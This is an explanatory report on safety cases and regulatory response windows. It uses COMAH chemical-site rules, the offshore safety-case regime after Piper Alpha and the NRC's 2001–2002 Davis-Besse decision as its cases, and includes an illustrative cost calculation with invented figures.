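# When AI developers must show regulators their safety cases

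## What a safety case is and how a regulator asks for one

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The organisation responsible for the system writes it, and in many industries a regulator then examines it. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). It has since spread to cars, health care and high-rise buildings, and to offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988. More recently, the AI companies Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their policies for managing severe risks from their models.

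Timing causes much of the difficulty. A serious safety analysis can take months, and the plant, aircraft or AI model under analysis is often already in use. A regulator has to decide when the analysis is due, how long the operator may take to respond, and what the operator may do with the system in the meantime.

### The parts of a safety case

The UK Ministry of Defence uses safety cases for the equipment it buys. Its guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), gives the standard definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The definition has four parts. The claim specifies what is safe and how safe it is. The evidence may be test results, calculations, operating history or expert judgement. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The operating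 conditions are the limits within which the claim holds.

The operator of an imaginary fuel depot, which fills its petrol tanks from a pipeline, claims that a tank will overflow less than once in 10,000 years. The argument is that a gauge warns the control room when a tank is nearly full, that a separate switch closes the inlet valve if nobody reacts, and that the two devices share no wiring or power supply, so one fault cannot disable both. The evidence consists of test records, failure-rate calculations and an inspection of the wiring. The conditions include a maximum pumping rate and a monthly test of the switch. If the depot later raises the pumping rate above the maximum, the safety case no longer covers the plant, because a tank may overflow before the valve has closed even if all the equipment is working.

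The argument is the part of a safety case that writers most easily leave out. Test certificates can show that a switch works, but someone still has to explain why a working switch makes the system safe enough. Feakins and colleagues find that a published outline of an AI safety case lacks this reasoning, because it attaches evidence to a claim about cyberattacks without explaining how the evidence supports the claim. They also warn of "paper safety", the habit of writing a safety case to rubber-stamp a conclusion.

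In the Ministry of Defence's scheme, the safety case is the whole body of argument and evidence, which grows from the first design to disposal, while the safety case report summarises it at a particular date. ASEMS calls for a new report at several milestones, including user trials, production and entry into service. An outside reader who has only the report sees the case as it stood on that date, so the report's age matters as much as its quality.

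### Three routes to the regulator

Under British rules for chemical sites, such an analysis can reach a regulator in all three ways. *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (COMAH) apply to sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. Operators in the upper of two tiers must write a "safety report" demonstrating that they have identified the possible major accidents and taken the necessary measures against them. The regulator is usually the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety authority, acting jointly with an environmental agency.

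The operator of a new site must send the regulator its report a "reasonable period" before construction and again before operation, though it need not repeat information that is still valid. It may not begin either step until the regulator has examined the report and sent back its conclusions. The operator must also wait for the regulator's conclusions before making modifications that change the site's inventory of dangerous substances. The regulator must reply within a "reasonable period" too, but no number of days is set. Since delay on either side keeps the plant idle, the operator has a strong reason to submit a complete report early.

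**An operator must review its report at least every five years.** It must do so sooner after a major accident, if new facts about safety emerge (including lessons from near misses), or if it plans a change with serious consequences for the hazard. If the operator revises the report, it must send the regulator the new text without delay, or before the change if a planned change prompted the revision. If it doesn't revise the report, it must still tell the regulator so in writing. The bar on starting did not apply to sites already covered when COMAH took effect on 1 June 2015. They had to bring their reports into line by 1 June 2016 at the latest, and could keep running in the meantime.

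Under Section 27 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, HSE may serve a notice on any person demanding the information it needs for its work. The notice specifies the form of the answer and a deadline. The section sets no minimum or maximum for the response window, which is the time between the request and the deadline. HSE needs the consent of the Secretary of State, who may give it for a whole class of cases. The request does not change how the plant runs, so the operator keeps earning while it writes and has much less incentive to hurry than it does before start-up. The regulator has to create that incentive through the deadline and the threat of consequences for missing it.

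### From a question to a penalty

Regulators usually begin informally. HSE's *Enforcement action* lists information and advice, given in person or in writing, first among its options. An informal question has no legal deadline, and at this stage the regulator is not trying to prove anything. But COMAH already requires a chemical operator to demonstrate to the regulator that it has taken all necessary measures, so the operator cannot reply that nobody has shown its plant to be dangerous.

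HSE can then serve a section 27 notice, which requires the recipient to produce the information. HSE must need the information for its functions, but it does not have to allege a breach or show that anyone is at risk.

Inspectors check that the operator can demonstrate appropriate precautions and that its safety report reflects actual conditions on site. Under COMAH, the regulator must not make inspections depend on receiving the operator's report. Within four months of an inspection, the regulator must tell the operator its conclusions and the actions it requires. If it has found an important breach, it must inspect again within six months.

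An order is the first step that directly changes what the operator may do. HSE's *Types of notice*, its guidance for inspectors, describes two main kinds:

- An improvement notice requires the recipient to put right a breach of the law. The inspector must believe that a breach exists and must allow at least 21 days. An appeal suspends the notice until the tribunal hears the case or the recipient withdraws it.
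- A prohibition notice forbids an activity until the recipient has removed the danger. The inspector must believe that the activity involves a risk of serious personal injury, but need not identify any breach. The notice can take effect at once, and an appeal does not automatically suspend it.

At chemical sites, the regulator must also prohibit operation where the operator's precautions are "seriously deficient". In judging this, it must take into account any serious failure to carry out the actions it demanded after an inspection. It may also prohibit operation merely because a required report or other information is late. This discretionary power matters most for response windows, because it lets the regulator stop a plant when the operator misses a deadline, without first proving that the plant is unsafe.

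According to HSE's *Conditions for a valid notice*, inspectors serving a notice must already have enough information to form the opinion that the law requires. If the recipient appeals, the burden shifts to the duty holder (the person or company with the legal duty) to make its case, according to HSE's *Drafting notices*. Inspectors may extend the period for compliance, but a duty holder who misses the date without having asked for more time should ordinarily be considered for prosecution.

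Many British safety duties require a company to do what is "reasonably practicable", which allows it to weigh the risk against the cost and effort of reducing it. In a prosecution, section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires the accused to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more, while the state must prove the rest of the case. In 1975 a member of Parliament asked the government to move that burden to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, saying that such defendants will already have considered what precautions were practicable as part of their legal duty (Hansard, *HC Deb 18 February 1975 vol 886 c325W*). The same reasoning supports the safety case, since the operator knows the plant best and should have done the thinking before anyone asks. For breaches of COMAH, the maximum penalty on indictment is two years in prison, a fine or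 both.

The regulator can take these steps out of order. An inspector who sees a serious danger on a first visit can prohibit the activity that day and ask for the analysis afterwards.

### Running, restricting or stopping while the answer is pending

Between the request and the answer, the operator can keep running as before, run under interim measures, or stop. An interim measure is a temporary restriction or safeguard that lowers the risk until the analysis or permanent repair is finished. The imaginary depot might halve its pumping rate and post a second person to watch the tanks.

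When a project passes a milestone with incomplete safety information, ASEMS treats interim measures as "caveats" on its safety case. The official in charge should ask how users will learn of each restriction and who will enforce it, since an unenforced speed limit, for example, would lower the risk stated in the safety case but not the actual risk. The official should also ask whether each restriction creates new hazards or interacts badly with the others. The guidance warns against rushing this decision to meet a project deadline.

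Interrupting some chemical processes mid-cycle is more hazardous than letting them finish, so HSE lets inspectors defer a prohibition, though they should do so only where stopping immediately is riskier than waiting. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a standing procedure for problems that emerge at running reactors, the *Integrated Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Process for Emergent Issues*. Its fifth revision lets staff match the effort of an evaluation to the problem's complexity and safety significance.

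A simple calculation shows what is at stake in the choice. All the figures in it are invented. Suppose that a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a major accident on any day, and that the accident would cost $10 billion. Suppose also that stopping costs $0.5 million a day in lost production, and that an interim measure costs $0.1 million a day and removes 80% of the risk. The expected cost of a day is

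*p* × (1 − *r*) × *L* + *c*

where *p* is the daily chance of an accident, *r* the share of the risk removed, *L* the loss if the accident happens and *c* the daily cost of the precaution. Running as before costs $1 million a day in expected loss. Under the interim measure the expected loss falls to $0.2 million, and with the cost of the measure the total is $0.3 million. The regulator has given the operator 60 days to answer.

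| Choice | Cost per day | Cost over 60 days | Cost over 60 days if the risk is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | $1.0 million | $60 million | $600 million |
| Interim measure | $0.3 million | $18 million | $126 million |
| Stop | $0.5 million | $30 million | $30 million |

The interim measure is the cheapest choice at the original estimate of a 1 in 10,000 daily risk. Stopping becomes cheaper once the risk passes 1 in 5,000, which is only double the estimate, and is cheapest by a wide margin at ten times the estimate. Running with no precautions is cheapest only if the daily risk is below 1 in 80,000. Few analysts could vouch for the probability of a rare accident to within a factor of two, especially before the safety analysis is finished.

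The length of the window does not change the ranking of the options, because every cost grows in proportion to it. A longer window does make a wrong choice more expensive. At the higher risk, each day under the interim measure costs $1.6 million more than a day of shutdown. A real plant would also face a one-off cost for shutting down and restarting, which would weigh heavily against a week's shutdown but much less against a year's.

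The calculation ignores whether harm is irreversible, because it treats a day's lost production and a fraction of a catastrophe as interchangeable. An operator can restart an idle plant, but money can't bring back the dead, and some contamination will remain after any cleanup budget is spent. A regulator who gives weight to that difference will stop a plant at a lower level of risk than the table suggests.

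The table also combines everyone's losses, so it doesn't show how much of the harm falls on outsiders. The operator pays the full cost of a shutdown but perhaps only part of the cost of an accident. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of American nuclear power, where the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for an accident and leaves a gap between the possible compensation and the possible damage. If the invented plant's owner would pay at most $1 billion of the $10 billion, running as before costs the owner only $0.1 million a day in expected loss, against $0.12 million with the interim measure and $0.5 million for a shutdown. Running as before is then the cheapest option for the owner but the most expensive for society, so an operator who does this arithmetic honestly can still give the regulator the wrong advice.

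Finally, the table assumes that nothing is learned during the 60 days, although their purpose is to find out what the risk is. Suppose the regulator thinks there is one chance in nine that the higher figure is right. The interim measure and the shutdown then have the same expected cost, $30 million. If the operator could settle the question on the first day, the regulator would impose the interim measure in eight cases out of nine and a shutdown in the ninth, at an average cost of about $19 million. The early answer therefore saves nearly $11 million on average, but most of that saving is lost if the answer arrives on day 59. Not every answer can come early, since some evidence takes time to accumulate and some can be gathered only while the plant runs. But if one part of the analysis would decide between the interim measure and a shutdown, the regulator has good reason to ask for that part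 first and the rest later.

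## Offshore oil platforms after Piper Alpha

After the Piper Alpha disaster, the British government asked for the most urgent parts of the analysis first. In November 1990 it wrote to the offshore oil industry to request a few safety studies immediately. Full safety cases were due three years later, and operating a platform without an accepted case became illegal two years after that. The more than 200 platforms and drilling rigs in British waters could keep working in the meantime.

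### The disaster and the inquiry

Piper Alpha was a North Sea oil platform run by the American company Occidental. On the night of 6 July 1988, workers tried to restart a pump, unaware that a safety valve was missing. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, believed this caused the gas leak behind the first explosion, according to a speech in Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament. Fires then spread and destroyed the platform, and 167 men died.

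John Wakeham, the energy secretary, presented Cullen's report on 12 November 1990. According to Hansard (1990), Cullen traced the disaster to failures of communication and weak management control. He also concluded that fewer men might have died in the accommodation block if someone had told them to get out by any means they could. Occidental had already paid a fine over an earlier accident in which its permit-to-work system broke down. Shifts use such a system to tell each other what equipment they have taken out of service. The government's investigators suspected that Occidental's system had failed again in the disaster.

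Government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found faults. Cullen objected that they paid too little attention to how the company managed safety. Frank Dobson, speaking for the opposition, quoted a harsher passage that called the inspectors "inadequately trained, guided and led". Wakeham replied to another member that Cullen had not questioned the effectiveness of inspection "in its own terms".

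Cullen wanted new regulations that would mostly set goals and leave operators to work out how to meet them. Wakeham defended this approach in Hansard (1991), saying platforms varied too much for detailed rules to cover every situation and such rules would obstruct better technology. Safety aims could also conflict, so each operator had to find the best balance on its own platform. Some detailed rules would remain, but the operator would have to present a safety case and the regulator would test it. The government immediately accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations.

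### Urgent studies and new valves

On the day the report came out, the Department of Energy's director of safety asked operators to act on several recommendations without waiting for legislation. According to Hansard (1991), the letter gave priority to four subjects:

- the risk of fire
- the hazards from smoke and gas
- the emergency systems
- evacuation, escape and rescue

Some of these had obvious precedents on Piper Alpha, where the automatic fire pumps were on manual control and life rafts would not inflate. An operator could check such things without first describing how it managed the whole platform, and could start fixing any faults it found immediately. The letter also called for work on standby vessels, emergency drills and the quantity of oil and gas in pipelines.

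During the disaster, pipelines kept discharging gas onto the burning platform, so regulations made in 1989, a year before Cullen reported, required emergency shutdown valves on pipelines. Cullen welcomed the valves but declined to require further isolation systems on the seabed at every platform. Because platforms differed so widely, he left that decision to be made in each platform's safety case.

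HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) found that the industry's first responses were mostly engineering work on existing platforms and design changes to new ones. Researchers at Aberdeen University, whom HSE had hired for part of the evaluation, estimated that companies spent or committed £2.3 billion to £2.6 billion on safety between Piper Alpha and the end of 1995. They attributed only £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion of this to the safety case regulations. The rest included the shutdown valves and other measures that companies could take without an accepted safety case.

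Operators also used interim measures. One closed part of its platform's living quarters until a major upgrade was finished and housed workers on a floating platform connected by a bridge. Jon Hudson, an HSE official involved in the new regime, gave this example in *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators* (1994). HSE's assessors checked that planned improvements would happen in good time.

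### What an operator had to demonstrate

*The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* required a safety case for every fixed platform and mobile rig. Barrell (1992), who headed HSE's new offshore division, explained the requirements in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*. An operator had to show that it had identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks and reduced them as far as reasonably practicable. It also had to show that its management system would keep the installation within the law, and that independent auditors would check that system.

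Another requirement was a temporary refuge, where the crew could shelter during an emergency before evacuating. Operators began to challenge this requirement almost as soon as Cullen reported, according to an academic critic in The Independent's *Five years later they are still in peril on the sea*. The final rules were more flexible than the draft. HSE accepted in its guidance that, on a small platform with large wells or pipes, rapid evacuation might protect people better than a shelter built to withstand a long fire.

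The regulator also had to accept the case. Onshore chemical companies at the time only had to supply certain information, but offshore operators had to demonstrate that their arrangements were adequate. Barrell argued that it would make no sense to require this demonstration without ruling on it. The operator remained responsible after HSE accepted the case, because it still controlled the platform. Failing to comply with an accepted safety case became an offence, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* explains.

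For new installations, the regulations set advance periods for submitting a safety case. Barrell said these would give HSE time to assess it and discuss it with the operator before anyone took "irrevocable decisions". A new fixed platform needed one case for its design and another for its operation. By March 1995 HSE had received 13 design cases, some of them too late for its comments to affect the project much. Some projects were already well advanced when the rules took effect, but HSE also blamed the amount of detail in the submissions. Engineers settle the details as a design progresses, so a detailed case will almost always arrive late. A regulator that receives the case earlier has more influence over the design, but less detail to examine.

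### Submit or stop

The regulations took effect on 31 May 1993. Operators of existing installations had to submit their safety cases by 30 November 1993. They could keep operating while HSE assessed the cases, but after 30 November 1995 it was illegal to run an installation without an accepted case.

The two years between these dates were for assessment and agreeing improvements. Barrell warned in Oil & Gas Journal's *Deadlines Set for New U.K. Offshore Safety Rules* (1992) that the period was "not meant to allow for late submissions". If a company submitted late, HSE might not finish its assessment in time, and the company would then have to stop production. Operators therefore had a commercial reason to meet the first deadline, even though any shutdown was two years away.

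A minister told Parliament that 214 of the 215 expected safety cases had arrived on time and that the last was delayed in transit from Norway, according to Hansard's *Offshore Safety*. HSE later reported that all 216 cases had arrived on time. One mobile rig did not have to submit a case because it was about to leave British waters.

The second deadline put as much pressure on HSE as on the operators. The government planned to raise the annual budget for offshore safety from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95. The new division had about 100 staff in April 1991 and 226 a year later, and aimed for about 400 by April 1994. HSE began with 64 cases, chosen so that every company would have one of its cases assessed early and could apply the lessons to the others.

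HSE still fell behind. Hudson admitted that assessors had examined some cases in too much detail and duplicated one another's work. They had also sent operators so many "issue notes", formal letters raising HSE's concerns, that they caused confusion. HSE then told its staff to discuss problems informally first and to write only if that failed.

HSE had planned to complete 118 assessments of existing installations by 31 March 1995, two-thirds of the way through the assessment period, but had completed 92 and accepted 89 cases. It had been accepting between five and six cases a month and needed about 16 a month to deal with the rest by the deadline. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difficulty, because many unfinished cases had only one or two technical questions left to resolve. But if HSE had missed the deadline, the law would have required platforms to stop operating even if their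 operators had submitted on time. A regulator in that position has a reason to accept weak cases, so such a rule works only if the regulator has enough staff to assess the cases it receives.

HSE used its power to withhold acceptance as leverage. Before accepting a case, it required answers to its most serious issue notes. By March 1995 it had sent 13 of these, plus 575 notes on problems that might prevent acceptance. Six mooring lines were replaced on one floating production platform, and safety upgrades on a fixed platform were brought forward by up to a year. The owner of one drilling rig failed to show that the risks were tolerable and would not commit to improvements. The owner withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain.

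### What the evaluation found

HSE estimated the effect on risk by studying 13 installations whose safety cases gave risk figures for before and after planned improvements. Together, the operators' figures implied four deaths a year before the work and 1.19 afterwards, a reduction of about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of that reduction.

On a rough estimate from these figures, leaving all the planned work until the end of the two-year assessment period would have added 5.6 expected deaths on these 13 installations, 4.6 of them on the three old platforms. The actual number was probably lower, since some work went ahead sooner. Even so, finishing the work on those three platforms a year earlier would have prevented as many expected deaths as finishing the work on the other ten more than four years earlier. HSE had good reasons to let each company learn from an early assessment,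 but the figures support putting the most dangerous platforms first.

The operators calculated these estimates themselves, and HSE had not tested whether the 13 installations were typical. The estimates are predictions about planned work, so they do not show that accidents had fallen. HSE acknowledged that commercial changes, other laws and the industry's own response to Piper Alpha probably contributed to the reduction.

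The Aberdeen researchers had the same difficulty separating causes. They interviewed managers at 21 companies, who generally supported the safety case regime. Managers at nine companies said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, while those at ten of the other 12 gave more credit to Cullen's report. In a separate survey of 1,102 offshore workers, 72% said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that someone was managing or reducing the risks. This is evidence of wide support, but it doesn't measure how much safer the regulations had made the platforms.

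### When the safety case becomes paperwork

Many managers complained to the Aberdeen researchers about bureaucracy. One objected to writing a separate safety case for each of several identical installations. In the workers' survey, more than a fifth of respondents thought that HSE was responsible for producing the safety cases. Workers who believe this are unlikely to use a safety case to question how their own platform operates.

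Charles Haddon-Cave made a much more serious criticism in his Nimrod Review of 2009. He had investigated a fire on a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but its writers had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. Haddon-Cave found that many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and so treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. An operator could make the same mistake about a platform that has produced oil for 20 years without a disaster. Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, but he wanted them to be shorter, to concentrate on the risks, and to be documents the aircraft's operators could understand and use.

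HSE had answered the paperwork complaint in its 1995 evaluation, arguing that much of the benefit came before the regulator read anything, because companies that expected close questioning examined their own platforms more thoroughly. One manager said the regulations had "forced us to go back to first principles". This effect is plausible but hard to measure, and HSE did not put a figure on it. The direct effect of the regulator's review looks modest. In a limited sample of issue notes, about 10% led to tangible safety improvements, 45% to a clearer argument in the safety case and 45% only to extra information. The notes that led to no tangible improvement may have changed only the document, though a clearer argument may still be valuable if it exposes a gap.

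An accepted case could also be wrong about the platform. Hudson described one that relied on the original drawings to show how the structure would relieve the pressure of an explosion. The operator had since modified the platform and added new equipment, so the drawings no longer matched it. HSE found the mismatch after accepting the case, when its inspectors compared the document with the platform. These inspections answer Haddon-Cave's criticism better than the acceptance process does, because an assessor in an office could have approved the case without learning that the drawings were out of date.

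Under the original 1992 rules, operators were expected to resubmit their safety cases every three years. *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* replaced those rules from April 2006. Under the current rules, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, an operator must thoroughly review its safety case at least every five years, and sooner if the regulator directs it to. It must also keep the case up to date between reviews, and a revision that makes a material change needs the regulator's acceptance before it takes effect.

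## The Davis-Besse reactor, 2001–2002

At Davis-Besse, a nuclear power station in Ohio, the part in doubt sat on top of the reactor and nobody could examine it properly while the plant was running, whereas HSE's inspectors could compare a safety case with a platform by walking around it. In August 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect this part by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, chose to explain why it could wait. The NRC drafted an order to close the plant but then agreed to a shutdown by 16 February 2002. Less than three weeks after the shutdown, FirstEnergy found that acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's steel lid.

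### Cracks and acid

Davis-Besse is a pressurised water reactor. The water that cools its fuel is under high pressure and contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. A carbon steel cap six inches (15 cm) thick, known as the vessel head, closes the top of the reactor vessel. Sixty-nine tubes called nozzles pass through the head, and most guide the control rods that shut the reactor down.

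The nozzles' nickel alloy can crack under stress in hot water. A crack along a nozzle's length lets water seep out. A crack around its circumference is more dangerous, because the nozzle may break off and shoot out of the head under pressure. Coolant would then escape through the hole, and if the emergency cooling also failed, the core would probably melt.

Leaking coolant can also damage the head. It usually flashes to steam and leaves dry crystals of boric acid, which do not corrode steel. But acid that stays wet can corrode carbon steel at up to four inches a year, according to an industry study cited in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review of the case by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress. The NRC had known about boric acid corrosion since at least 1979, but in 2001 it was focused on the cracks.

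### What the NRC asked

Early that year, the owner of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running almost halfway around two nozzles. The only outward signs were deposits of boric acid, each less than a cubic inch. An ordinary visual check could miss such a deposit, especially on a head dirty from other leaks.

The NRC responded on 3 August 2001 by sending Bulletin 2001-01, *Circumferential Cracking of Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Penetration Nozzles*, to the owners of all 69 operating pressurised water reactors. The bulletin divided the plants into four groups. Five reactors already had cracked nozzles. Another seven, including Davis-Besse, were highly susceptible to cracking because they had run for almost as long as Oconee's worst reactor at similar temperatures. The rest were at moderate or low risk.

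Every owner had 30 days to describe its nozzles, its inspections over the past four years and anything that had kept inspectors from seeing the bare metal. The NRC estimated that an answer would take 140 hours of work. Owners of plants in the two highest-risk groups also had to give their inspection plans. If they did not intend to inspect before 31 December 2001, they had to explain why the plant would still meet the safety rules until the inspection. Owners of moderate-risk plants had to answer a similar question about their next refuelling shutdown. All owners had to report any cracks within 30 days of restarting after their next refuelling shutdown.

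The bulletin requested information but did not require inspections. The NRC issued it under the same power it used for its 2012 letters after Fukushima. Owners had to reply in writing and under oath, and the NRC could use the replies to decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke a licence.

NRC staff told the agency's Inspector General that the year-end date had no scientific basis (NRC Inspector General, 2002, *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head*). They chose it because five months gave owners time to use a planned shutdown or arrange an extra one, and because few contractors could do the inspections. This was a sensible way to set a date for a dozen plants, but when FirstEnergy asked for a later one, the staff could not explain why 31 December was safer than 1 January.

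### FirstEnergy's case for waiting

FirstEnergy replied on 4 September. It accepted that Davis-Besse was highly susceptible but said it would not inspect until the plant's next refuelling, due to begin at the end of March 2002. It sent more information in October and argued its case in meetings and telephone calls until mid-November.

FirstEnergy's technical argument relied heavily on the condition of the nozzles during refuelling shutdowns in 1996, 1998 and 2000. The photographs it submitted were so poor that the NRC's staff did not accept them as grounds for an exception. FirstEnergy also argued that an extra shutdown would be expensive and might affect the region's winter electricity supply, that specialised inspectors were hard to book, and that a separate inspection would expose workers to more radiation.

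Meanwhile, the other owners were giving way. By 1 November, ten of the 12 high-risk reactors had passed an inspection or were due to have one by the end of the year. The NRC gave an eleventh, D.C. Cook Unit 2 in Michigan, until 19 January because it had already been shut down for about a month that autumn. That left Davis-Besse as the only one of the 12 without a settled inspection date.

All six of the other reactors from Davis-Besse's manufacturer had cracked nozzles, and three had the more dangerous kind of crack. On 19 November the NRC wrote to FirstEnergy that there was "a more than reasonable likelihood" of cracking at Davis-Besse too.

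### The order the NRC did not issue

NRC staff had begun drafting a shutdown order in October while they continued to talk to FirstEnergy. On 16 November the director of the reactor office sent the draft to the agency's chief executive. In his covering memorandum, he called it "unacceptable" for a plant to run past 31 December without the inspection. The order would have been only the NRC's second to shut down an operating plant. The first was in 1987, when the agency caught control room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

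At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the draft had reached the commissioners and asked whether the company could do anything to make the order unnecessary. FirstEnergy returned the next day with a package of interim measures:

- It would lower the reactor's operating temperature from 605°F to 598°F to slow the cracking.
- It would assign an operator to start the emergency cooling if a nozzle failed.
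- It would bring the refuelling shutdown forward to 16 February at the latest.

One NRC official later told GAO that such a small drop in temperature would barely affect crack growth over seven weeks, and called the measures "window dressing". NRC staff valued the operator more, but after accepting the package they learned that FirstEnergy planned to give the task to someone who already had other duties.

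In *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision* (2003), Steven Long, a senior risk analyst at the NRC, described a meeting at which a manager called for a show of hands on the order. Long was one of three people who favoured it. The technical reviewers supported the order, but the managers, who outnumbered them, opposed it. Everyone agreed that a nozzle was unlikely to break off before 16 February, but Long objected when the agency later treated this as agreement that waiting raised no significant safety concern.

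The NRC accepted FirstEnergy's offer within days. NRC staff reported that "sufficient information is available to justify operation" until the new date. *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, a critique that advocacy groups published in July 2002, opens with that sentence. FirstEnergy did not receive the NRC's written assessment until December 2002, a year after the decision.

### How the NRC estimated the risk

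The assessment included an estimate of the extra risk to the reactor core, which the NRC made in two steps. Staff first put the chance that a cracked nozzle would cause a loss of coolant at 2% a year, drawing partly on information from FirstEnergy. They then took FirstEnergy's own figure for the chance that such an accident would damage the core, which was 0.27%. Multiplying the two gives the extra risk of core damage:

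0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 a year, or about 1 in 18,500

The NRC put the risk over the seven-week delay at 1 in 200,000. (Scaling down the annual figure gives a somewhat higher risk, about 1 in 140,000.) NRC officials later disputed that this was the estimate they had used, but GAO found nothing in the agency's records to support them.

Even this estimate was high by the NRC's own standards. The agency generally refused owners' requests for licence changes that would add more than 1 in 100,000 to the annual risk of core damage. The Davis-Besse figure was over five times that. Another guideline, for relaxing a plant's operating limits, suggested a ceiling of 1 in 2 million for the whole period, and the seven-week estimate was ten times higher. Officials answered that the situation was temporary and that the NRC had at times allowed much greater risks at other plants.

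Long also found a flaw in the reasoning. Staff had justified the delay by counting only the risk from 1 January to 16 February, which they found to be within the limit for licence changes. But the danger already existed before 1 January. Long argued that if staff had applied the same test to the 150 days between the bulletin and the end of the year, they could not have justified waiting even until 31 December. The NRC's own estimate of 1 in 18,500 a year supports his argument, since it puts the risk over those 150 days at about 1 in 45,000, more than double the limit.

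Three academic nuclear engineers who advised GAO concluded that the estimate was too low, mainly because it ignored corrosion of the head. They thought a proper analysis would have shown so much uncertainty that the number was of questionable value. The estimate also covered only 65 of the 69 nozzles, because FirstEnergy had discounted the chance that those nearest the centre would break off. The four it left out included the one that turned out to be cracked around its circumference and the two where leaking coolant had eaten into the head.

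### The cavity

After the shutdown, workers removed about 900 pounds (400 kg) of boric acid from the vessel head and found three cracked nozzles. The cracking was about as extensive as NRC staff had predicted. On 7 March 2002 FirstEnergy found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the head, which nobody had predicted.

The acid had gone all the way through the carbon steel, leaving only the stainless steel lining to hold back the reactor's coolant at that spot. The lining was less than a third of an inch (8 mm) thick and was not designed to withstand the pressure. It had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking.

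An NRC inspection team concluded that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years. In 2004 the agency estimated in a preliminary analysis that the head might have lasted another two to 13 months after 16 February, but cautioned that the rates of corrosion and cracking were poorly known. *Regulating the NRC* (Schaefer, 2002) reports that an NRC official said the agency would have closed the plant at once if it had known about the hole. FirstEnergy replaced the head and the plant's management, and the NRC let the reactor restart in March 2004. By then the shutdown had cost the company about $640 million.

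### The argument over the decision

The Inspector General reported in December 2002 that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that the NRC seemed to want absolute proof that a plant was dangerous before closing it, when the lack of reasonable assurance that it was safe should have been enough. According to his report, the director of the reactor office said he had never intended to issue the order because he had no legal basis for it, although the agency's lawyers had approved the draft.

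The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected most of this on behalf of all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel* (Meserve, 2003). He argued that the bulletin had always allowed owners to justify a later inspection, and that FirstEnergy had done so. He said the draft order was a precaution in case the company failed to justify the delay, and that no senior official remembered the director expressing doubts about the order's legal basis. He added that the inspection had proved the staff right about the cracks, and he called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to criticise them over corrosion they did not know about. He conceded that staff should have documented their reasons sooner and made sure that they and FirstEnergy understood the interim measures in the same way.

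Meserve was right that the bulletin allowed exceptions. His point about hindsight is weaker, because the inspection would have revealed the condition of the reactor head. Staff could reasonably have failed to predict the cavity, but they could still have recognised how much they would not know until someone inspected the head.

GAO found no evidence either way on whether money drove the decision. It did not necessarily fault the decision, given what the NRC knew at the time, but it criticised how the agency had reached it. NRC staff had no guidance on when to shut a plant, so they used the guidance for licence changes, which lists five safety principles. In September 2001 they judged that Davis-Besse failed four of the five. GAO found no record of how FirstEnergy's measures had changed that judgement. It recommended specific guidance for shutdown decisions, but the NRC said it did not need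 it.

The stronger criticism concerns the standard of proof. GAO described a "Catch-22" in which the NRC needed proof of a leak to order a shutdown but could get that proof only by shutting the plant down. Meserve replied that an order based on safety did not require absolute proof. But Long recalled that managers would accept an order only if staff showed that the plant was breaking a rule or that its risk was too high for "adequate protection" of the public. Staff could not show a violation without an inspection, and the NRC had never set a number for how much risk was too high. Long calculated that two of the 69 reactors could have lost a nozzle every year without exceeding the risk the agency seemed willing to tolerate. The NRC's regulations, by contrast, required an "extremely low probability" of leaks and ruptures.

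Long argued that an order to inspect would only enforce a request for information, and so should need less evidence than a finding that the owner had broken its licence. The NRC could have relied on what it knew about similar reactors, all of which had leaked. Managers objected to using that record to judge whether Davis-Besse was breaking the rules, yet they accepted a risk estimate that drew on laboratory tests and other plants. Long's argument is persuasive because it requires less evidence for a smaller demand. His approach would also have kept the burden on FirstEnergy, where the bulletin had first put it. COMAH gives British regulators a comparable power over chemical sites that are late in submitting information.

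### False statements

The NRC requires owners to give it complete and accurate information, and it told GAO that it has to rely heavily on them to do so. FirstEnergy had not met this requirement. Its answers relied on past inspections, but its staff had been able to see and clean only parts of the head, working through small openings in the structure around it. FirstEnergy had put off modifying that structure for more than a decade, mainly because of the cost. After the 2000 refuelling, the company recorded that workers had cleaned the head, although much of the acid was still there.

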